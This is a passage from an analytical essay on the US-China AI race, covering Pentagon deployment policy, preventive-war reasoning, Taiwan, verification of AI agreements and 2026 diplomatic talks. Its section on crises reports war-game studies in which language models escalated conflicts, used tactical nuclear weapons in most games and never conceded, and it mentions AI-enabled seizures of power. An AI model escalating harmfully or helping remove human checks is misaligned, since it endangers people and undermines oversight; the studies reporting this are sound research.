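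Moonshot gave up a modest amount of performance. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the loss was about a sixth of the improvement, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still became the leading open model. Removing the material also does nothing to prevent loss of control. But the decision is some evidence against a race to the bottom, because Moonshot gave up performance for safety even though it was behind and based in China, which American officials accuse of carelessness.

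### The Pentagon's orders

More direct evidence comes from the American military. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy as a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" and predicts that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future".

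The remark is more ambiguous than people who quote it usually acknowledge. Hegseth never defines alignment, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligns" to describe policies that agree with one another. He may have meant that officials should not wait for every department to agree, rather than that they should accept AI systems with the wrong goals.

Hegseth's other instructions are clearer. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules, and tells officials to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war". He creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, whereas Graylin says the usual accreditation can take more than twelve months. The memorandum also requires officials to measure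 how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but does not require them to count accidents.

*War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official news article, quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such barriers, including testing, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Here a government chose speed over at least some safety checks and gave military rivalry as its reason. Hegseth names no country, but he writes of staying ahead of "our adversaries" and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. This is better evidence than anything from the companies, because their competitors are mostly domestic.

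The strategy shows only what officials ordered. A slow approval process may protect nobody, and a newer model may be more reliable than the one it replaces. Showing that racing had caused harm would require a case in which the board waived a test and the system then failed because of a fault the test would have caught. The strategy also concerns the military use of existing models, so it does not show that Washington would rush the development of superintelligence, though a government that regards testing as an obstacle in one military contest may well regard it that way in another.

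### Why a government might attack first

No country has gone to war over who builds advanced AI, so the evidence that racing could lead to war comes from theory, the history of other weapons, and simulations.

A government considering a preventive attack has to ask how likely its rival is to succeed, whether success would be decisive, whether an attack would stop it and what the attack might lead to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see an 80 per cent chance that the United States will build superintelligence, a 50 per cent chance that it would then dominate China, and a 50 per cent chance that an attack would prevent this. Attacking lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points. If it also carries a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war twice as bad as domination, the expected harm is equivalent to 30 points, so they hold back. If they become certain that superintelligence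 would be decisive, the benefit of attacking rises to 40 points and they attack, even though the American project itself hasn't changed.

History suggests that such attacks happen mostly when the target cannot hit back with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, and the Soviet Union also held back in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal. The United States, by contrast, has thousands of warheads with which it could respond to an attack on its data centres.

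But nuclear history may understate the danger of an AI race. In 1969 Soviet leaders could let China's arsenal grow and still rely on their own. A government that believed a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear forces could not wait as safely. Fearon's list of countermeasures gives good reasons to think this belief would be mistaken. As Rendall and colleagues point out, though, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch their weapons in a crisis. A leader who thinks his missiles may soon be useless has less reason to wait before responding to an ambiguous warning.

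### Misjudged power and Taiwan

Wars can also start because both sides expect to win. Fearon set out the logic in 1995. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 5. Each expects to gain 55 by fighting, so it will refuse any settlement worth less. Together they demand 110, but there is only 100 to divide. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would accept as little as 45, so they could reach a deal.

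AI could make this kind of disagreement more common, because its capabilities are hard to count. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of them are imprecise, and that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers had already got into its systems. A government can't easily correct such errors by showing its strength. It can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it demonstrates a secret way into its rival's network, the rival will close it.

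These dangers center on Taiwan, because the American laboratories depend on its chip factories. American export controls let China buy few of the best chips, so China would lose less than the United States if the factories stopped. If Chinese leaders came to accept the American theory of decisive advantage, as Triolo fears, they could blockade Taiwan to slow American AI without striking American soil.

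There are strong reasons to doubt that the AI race would lead China to attack Taiwan. Chinese manufacturers import huge numbers of ordinary chips from the island, and an invader could not keep its advanced chip factories running without foreign equipment, spare parts and engineers. A blockade would not stop data centres that already had their chips. China also claimed Taiwan decades before AI mattered to anyone's strategy. The race adds a motive to this old dispute, which is strongest if the United States is close to AGI and still dependent on Taiwan. Building chip factories in America would weaken that motive, but it might also make Americans less willing to defend Taiwan.

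### Machines in a crisis

Faster weapons leave less time to discover a mistake. In 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. To make that judgment, he needed time to think and an understanding of why a country would launch a nuclear attack.

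Rendall and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that an AI would do as well. Systems short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively, they can inherit their designers' biases, and an adversary may be able to manipulate them. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Kenneth Payne, who has suggested that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the officials avoided. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues think automation might still tempt weaker states that are losing ground. Automation can also affect a war well before anyone considers using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's new Agent Network project is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps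 from finding a target to destroying it.

War games give some idea of how AI models behave when they make military and diplomatic decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five language models ran simulated worlds of eight countries each. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

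In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a game had a deadline.

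The models may have escalated because nobody could die in the game, so the 95 per cent figure is not a forecast. The experiments are relevant to whether racing makes war more likely only if governments give such systems real influence. A military that judges its officers by how quickly they adopt AI is more likely to give the systems that influence before anyone knows how they behave under pressure. The GPT-5.2 result also shows that limited testing can mislead, because someone who had tried the model only without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

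AI might instead make crises safer. Rendall and colleagues cite work suggesting this, including Sarah Kreps's 2025 essay *Racing toward clarity*. AI could give leaders better information, might be less subject to the emotions and errors of judgement that distort human decisions, and could help monitor arms control agreements. A system that had compared thousands of false alarms might have recognised the one Petrov faced faster than he did, and more reliably than another officer in his place.

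Kreps goes further and concludes that speeding up AGI could increase stability. This is plausible if the most dangerous time is when nobody knows what AGI can do, because faster development would shorten it. But faster development would also give governments less time to learn how far to trust the new systems. Most of the benefits in a crisis also don't require anyone to reach AGI first. The US and China could each use AI to check their own warning systems for false alarms, and each would be safer if the other's systems worked well.

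## Whose lead would be better for the rest of the world

Someone who accepts all the dangers of racing can still support the US in the race if Chinese dominance would be bad enough for everybody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the hope that a victorious liberal democracy would either leave other countries mostly alone or spread democracy to them. People outside the US and China, who have no say in either government, have good reason to ask how strong the evidence for this is.

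### What restrains a government

Famines provide some of the best evidence that political systems matter. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had one, because newspapers report hunger and governments that expect to face voters respond. China had neither a free press nor competitive elections between 1959 and 1961, when tens of millions of people starved while officials reported good harvests.

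If American police use facial recognition to arrest the wrong people, a reporter can publish the story, a judge can order the police to stop, and voters can remove whoever approved the system. These checks often fail, but a one-party state lacks them.

There is plenty of evidence about how the Chinese government uses AI. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and original tests of language models. Developers must test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, many of them political, and must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Police, courts and prisons use AI, and Beijing is pressing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. The state also pays for models that can monitor communication in Uyghur,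 Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies see little profit in languages with so few speakers.

The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded this work, and a think tank set up to advise the Australian government published it, so neither organization is neutral about Beijing. But much of the evidence comes from Chinese regulations and tenders. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) also places China among the world's worst countries for internet freedom.

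Aschenbrenner raises a larger fear, that obedient machines could make this kind of rule permanent. Repressive governments often fall when the people who enforce their orders stop obeying. In August 2024 Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country after the army declined to keep firing on protesters. Freedom House has since recorded strong improvements in internet freedom there and in other countries that removed repressive leaders. AI could also stop such an uprising earlier, by identifying the organisers before a crowd forms.

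No government has got that far. Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that Chinese censorship still depends on people for political and cultural judgement, though they expect it to need fewer of them. An automated dictatorship might also survive every revolt and still break up over who commands its obedient machines when the ruler dies. Even so, Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable.

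However, China built its censorship and surveillance systems while it was behind in AI. The American lead did not prevent them, and a bigger lead seems unlikely to free anyone in Xinjiang. China's record of repression therefore supports racing only if a Chinese victory would add to the harm.

The most likely additional harm from a Chinese lead is the spread of its surveillance methods abroad. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, and say it wants to monitor minority-language speakers in other countries too. So far, though, it has mostly sold such tools to governments that wanted them, which is bad for the people those governments watch but much less serious than China ruling them. China might want much more if nobody could resist it. For both China and the United States, behaviour under constraint is weak evidence of what they would do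 without it.

### Restraints that stop at the border

Sen's work on famine also gives reason to doubt that a democracy will protect foreigners, who cannot vote in it. In 1943 a famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal, which Britain ruled. Britain had a parliament, independent courts and a fairly free press, but Bengalis could not vote out the cabinet in London. India, whose citizens can vote out their government, has had no famine on that scale since independence.

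The United States also gives foreigners little direct protection from its power. Its law lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A Nigerian injured by an American drone strike cannot vote against the programme and can expect little from an American court. Foreigners do have some indirect protection. American reporters exposed the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and opposition at home helped to end the war in Vietnam. Chinese reporters could not expose abuses by their own army in the same way. But this protection depends on American voters caring about people they will never meet, and it often comes late.

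Democracies also build tools of control for use at home. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and the platform Chinese police use to flag suspects in Xinjiang. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected these features to differ greatly between political systems. Police used records that other agencies had gathered for other purposes, rules were too weak to deter misuse, and the people responsible for supervising the systems often failed to do so.

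The comparison covers how people designed and ran the systems, not how much harm the systems did, so it doesn't equate a British police van with mass detention in Xinjiang. Ryan and colleagues think the crucial difference is intent, because democracies usually cause such harm by neglect and China causes it by design. Intent matters for blame, but whether anyone can make the government stop matters more to the person under surveillance.

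### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models without restrictions, and in March it designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

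In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and blocked the wider ban. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them and had no real grounds for thinking it would sabotage its own model. A month later an appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during important operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

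The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument. Voters choose the president but not Anthropic's leaders, so a company that decides what the army may do with its equipment is also exercising power without much accountability. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, but a much weaker reason to punish the company for refusing.

The case is evidence of restraints on the US government, since a company defied the military, sued it and won much of its case in open court, which a Chinese company could hardly try. But the refusal did little to stop the Pentagon from getting AI. Fortune reports that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Anthropic's safeguard also concerned mass *domestic* surveillance, so the ban would have covered only Americans even if the company had won everything it asked for.

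Other recent evidence on the United States is mixed. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rates one of eight areas of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as a serious concern. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the United States still counts as free online but that its internet freedom has declined substantially, partly because federal authorities put online activists under mass surveillance and prosecuted journalists who had covered protests. The United States remains much freer than China, but the gap has narrowed, and any decisive American advantage would go to whichever government held office at the time.

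### Whether the restraints would survive victory

American courts could resist the Pentagon in 2026 partly because the Pentagon still needs companies to build its models, soldiers to carry out its orders and Congress to pay for both. A government that controlled superintelligence might not need any of them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that AI could turn liberal democracies authoritarian as well as make existing dictatorships more stable. It identifies three groups that might seize an automated army: foreign enemies who hack it, employees of the companies that build it, and leaders already in office, in a "self-coup". In the extreme case, one person could end up with almost all the world's power.

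Checks on government power could also disappear without a coup. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes automated systems that handle regulation and enforcement with little human oversight, and adds that democratic governments have greatly increased their spending on AI surveillance. An official who thinks an order is illegal can delay it, leak it or resign, and replacing her with software removes that small check.

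Even people who expect the winner to dominate the world can't be sure that the winning state would hold together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes this as an unresolved problem for their view. In China, too, a faction or a company might take that power from the Communist Party.

### The objection to any hegemon

China's objection to any monopoly on AI would hold even against a well-behaved monopolist. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason in *Republicanism* (1997), where he defines freedom as not living at another's mercy. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master may change his mind or die and leave the estate to a crueller son. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would not meet this objection, because other countries could not hold the winner to it.

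This is a strong objection to dominance by any state, China included. It also counts against the Communist Party's rule at home. If it is wrong for one state to hold unchecked power over another, it is hard to see why a party may hold it over 1.4 billion people. Beijing can't object to the first and defend the second without saying that states matter more than the people in them.

The objection also doesn't settle what to do if someone is going to dominate anyway. A slave who can't escape still has reason to prefer the kinder master. So supporters of an American lead can grant that every hegemon is unjust and still argue that an American one would be the least bad, provided a world without a hegemon isn't achievable.

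### Countries that are neither

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The survey excluded China and asked about regulation, not who should dominate. Still, the results suggest a mild preference for the United States over China, and no majority for either.

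Many governments have declined to choose between the United States and China. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop it, both without a vote. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Signing commits governments to little, so it is better evidence of what they want to be seen supporting than of what they would make sacrifices for.

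Poorer countries also rank the dangers differently. CNAS, which wants a large American lead, admits that developing countries have been sceptical of American warnings about extinction, and that some fear strict safety rules would keep them from using AI fully. Their position is understandable, since a clinic without a doctor has more to gain from a competent medical AI than a hospital in Boston does. But CNAS also points out that countries far from the frontier are less equipped to cope when advanced technology fails, so they have a large stake in safety too.

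Some countries outside the race are already being harmed. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese fishing vessels use AI platforms to locate fish in the waters of Mauritania and Vanuatu, where local crews have nothing comparable. CNAS says that American companies working abroad, for their part, often accommodate "techno-authoritarianism", meaning rule through digital surveillance and censorship, and sometimes actively support it.

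Because the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, most other countries will have to get advanced AI from one or the other. Having two suppliers gives these countries bargaining power that they would lose if either supplier had a monopoly. If Washington threatened to cut off Kenya's access to American AI, for example, Kenya could run a Chinese model it had already downloaded, which would make the threat less effective.

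Interests differ across the rest of the world. Taiwan and Japan, which live with Chinese military pressure, have more to fear from a Chinese lead than Brazil does. Governments and their citizens may also disagree. According to Hendrix and Jahangir, only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House considers free online. A ruler elsewhere may welcome Chinese censorship tools for the same reason his citizens should fear them, so the number of governments friendly to each side is a poor guide to whose lead would be better for their people.

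### How much better it would have to be

Comparing an American victory with a Chinese one leaves out the current situation, in which neither country dominates. Racing might prevent Chinese dominance, but it might also replace shared leadership with American dominance. The moral case for racing depends heavily on how likely each of these effects is relative to the other.

The hypothetical race discussed earlier raises the chance of American dominance by ten percentage points and the chance of losing control by one, so the other outcomes together become eleven points less likely. Here, losing control scores 0 and shared leadership, with no dominant power, scores 100. American dominance also scores 100 if America's restraints survive, which is generous, and the same as Chinese dominance if they don't. The table gives the share of the eleven points that must come from Chinese dominance, rather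 than shared leadership, before racing improves the world's prospects.

| Chance that American restraints survive | If Chinese dominance scores 0 | If it scores 40 | If it scores 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 15% | 45% |
| 80% | 27% | 33% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| 20% | 82% | 88% | Racing never helps |

Comparing only American dominance with Chinese dominance assumes that all eleven points come from Chinese dominance, and on that assumption racing is better in every case except the last. If the share is lower, the strength of American institutions matters a great deal. Even someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction should oppose this race if American restraints have a 50 per cent chance of surviving and less than 55 per cent of the eleven points come from Chinese dominance.

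A supporter of racing can reply that 100 is too high a score for shared leadership. CNAS expects two nearly equal powers to drag down each other's standards, and they might also go to war. If shared leadership scores only 70, Chinese dominance scores 40 and American restraints have an even chance of surviving, the required share falls from 61 to 21 per cent. The case for racing therefore depends as much on how badly shared leadership would turn out as on how bad Chinese dominance would be.

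Most of the public evidence suggests that China is not yet sprinting. If that is right, and followers stay only months behind, Chinese dominance is not the likeliest alternative to an American race, and most of the eleven points would come from shared leadership. An American sprint might also provoke a Chinese one and make Chinese dominance more likely than before. In that case, even a very large moral difference between the two governments would count against racing.

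## Whether limits could be agreed and checked

Supporters of racing often call it necessary, arguing that the only alternative is a promise from Beijing that nobody could verify. This argument would be much weaker if the two governments could check each other's compliance, though either might still refuse a verifiable agreement.

Inspectors would not need to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who led American missile negotiations under President Reagan, set out the usual standard in 1988. Verification is good enough if it reveals a serious violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheat any benefit. Suppose a secret project needs 18 months to build a dangerous AI system. If inspectors notice it after six months, the other side has a year to protest, impose sanctions or try to catch up. If the project's AI starts to speed up the research, that year might shrink to weeks.

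### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because so few companies can make the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, and the factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments could register each chip by serial number and record every sale, but they would miss chips sold before the count began or made in secret factories. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have promised to help with the count, but it would not help much if it meant to cheat.

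Inspectors inside a data centre could check the chips against the register and trace the cables that connect the chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas chips running a trained model for customers can work in small groups. An agreement could therefore allow a country many chips but restrict the fast links between them. But inspectors cannot tell from the hardware what program it is running, and developers can spread one training run across several sites. Each government would also worry that the other's inspectors were there to steal models or look for weaknesses that hackers could use.

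Power use can reveal sites that nobody has declared. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot the substations and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show whether they are running. Spy agencies can do this without the other country's consent. But they cannot tell a training run from a video service by its power use, and a site with 1,000 chips may draw no more than a hospital.

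Checking the training itself is harder. A developer could record the data and settings it used, save copies of the model as it learned, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record so that nobody could alter it later without being detected. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen short stretches of the training on computers both sides trusted. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, inspectors who reran 60 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false record.

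Inspectors would learn nothing about undeclared chips from these reruns. They might also miss progress made after the main training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, which from outside looks much like serving customers. Running thousands of copies of a model to do AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would start, also looks much like serving customers.

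*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI without exposing secrets. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify such rules by combining these approaches, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

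Combining verification methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. If each of three independent methods misses a violation 40 per cent of the time, all three will miss it about 6 per cent of the time. But a secret data centre would escape the chip monitors, the attached devices and the inspectors, because nobody would know to use them there. Spies or whistleblowers might still expose it. An American engineer who learned of a secret project could go to a newspaper or to Congress, while a Chinese engineer who spoke out would risk prison. Washington would therefore have to rely more on its spies than Beijing would.

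### When less hardware is enough

Better algorithms threaten all these methods because they reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed to build a given system falls by three-quarters each year. A system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in three years and about 100 in five. The 1,600 chips would draw just over two megawatts, which would be easy to overlook, and the 100 would fit in one room.

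The same rate would undermine the monitoring in Plan A, the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If monitors missed 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, in about three years those chips could do nearly as much as all the world's chips can do today.

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters of chips or by restricting research on algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would do both. It would cover clusters of more than 16 advanced chips and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on data centres. But researchers need chips to test most ideas about algorithms, so limits on hardware would probably slow the discoveries that would make those limits less effective.

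Limits on AI may become harder to check over time, which is a reason to negotiate early. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal once an American victory is certain, but by then a dangerous project might need far fewer chips, so inspectors would find it harder to spot. But many of the tools for checking compliance don't exist yet, so an agreement signed now would have to begin with chip counts, satellites and visits to data centres.

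### Three precedents

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but Soviet diplomats wanted it to destroy them first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

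Hatz reviews several explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that a rival will never consider such a proposal fair. Their objection applies equally to Aschenbrenner's deal. Zaidi and Dafoe also find some reason for hope in the period from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb led influential people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up the American monopoly. A severe AI accident might have a similar effect, but the earlier shock did not lead to an agreement.

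Bitter rivals can accept foreign inspectors at some of their most secret sites, as Washington and Moscow eventually did. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. New START, which they signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year.

However, the first of those treaties came 41 years after Baruch's speech, and neither is still in force. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

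An AI agreement would also be harder to check than a nuclear one. A missile is a large object with one purpose, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had so many warheads that a few hidden ones would have changed little. If a lead in AI can be decisive, a single hidden project could shift the balance of power. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping other countries from getting the weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

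The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

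A large state can break a promise for many years if nobody is allowed to inspect its laboratories, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. But the Soviet deception didn't make American restraint a mistake. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons. A similar deception about superintelligence could do far more harm to the honest side.

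Training a leading AI model currently requires buildings that satellites can find, as they can find missile bases. But the same equipment can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes, as can the equipment used to make germ weapons. If projects keep needing less hardware, AI will become more like germ weapons, and missile treaties that relied on inspections will be a worse guide to limiting it.

Critics of the nuclear analogy think it misleads people about AI in general. Hatz lists their main objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, its progress is fast and unpredictable, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that comparing the two can be useful even where they differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't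 support citing New START as proof that an AI treaty would work. One difference is that better software can reduce the computing power an AI system needs, but not the kilograms of plutonium a plutonium bomb needs.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled, and they advise both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials to future talks.

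In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to imagine how they could confirm that a future launch order will come from a person. The statement also required little concession from either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. The two presidents left open whether AI could produce the warnings and advice on which a president would base the decision to launch.

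President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that the talks remain a modest exchange about cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems, leaving out export controls and not attempting anything like an arms-control deal.

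On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the US and Chinese governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

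Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced an agreement on regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
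| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both terms refer to AI in general. It could cause trouble if a later American government went back to the older meaning of superintelligence, because "SI incidents" would then seem to exclude almost everything that has gone wrong so far.

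A more serious problem is that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House gave no definition. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. China's foreign ministry separately announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

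Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That objection doesn't rule out a treaty like New START, which bound only two countries and had their own officers do the inspecting.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

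Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report on the Chinese government's website. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two approaches as contrasting. Yet Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured some minimal safeguards, though they had not discussed what these would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treats this as an agreement, but it has very little content without specific safeguards.

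The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which he considered a major achievement of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first applying the agreement to "any military decisions" by AI, but later saying only that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The broader version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrower one would allow it as long as a general had ordered the operation. The narrower version would also allow the Pentagon's plan to develop AI agents for carrying out the kill chain.

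The official Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but doesn't mention military decisions. The leaders may have agreed and Beijing chose not to publish it, or Bessent may have read more into a general remark than Xi intended. Without Chinese confirmation or a joint text, the military pledge is only an American report of an agreement. Both governments' statements do include the regular talks and the incident channel.

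The next round of talks was due in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor AsiaOne's report of his interview describes a separate round of AI talks there. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether talking changes the incentives

Talks without binding limits leave most of the reasons for racing in place, because coming first is still as valuable and a government that goes ahead faces no penalty. But talks could affect what each government expects the other to do. This could matter because, in the earlier worked example, deploying a dangerous system was the better choice only if the rival was more than 60 per cent likely to deploy one.

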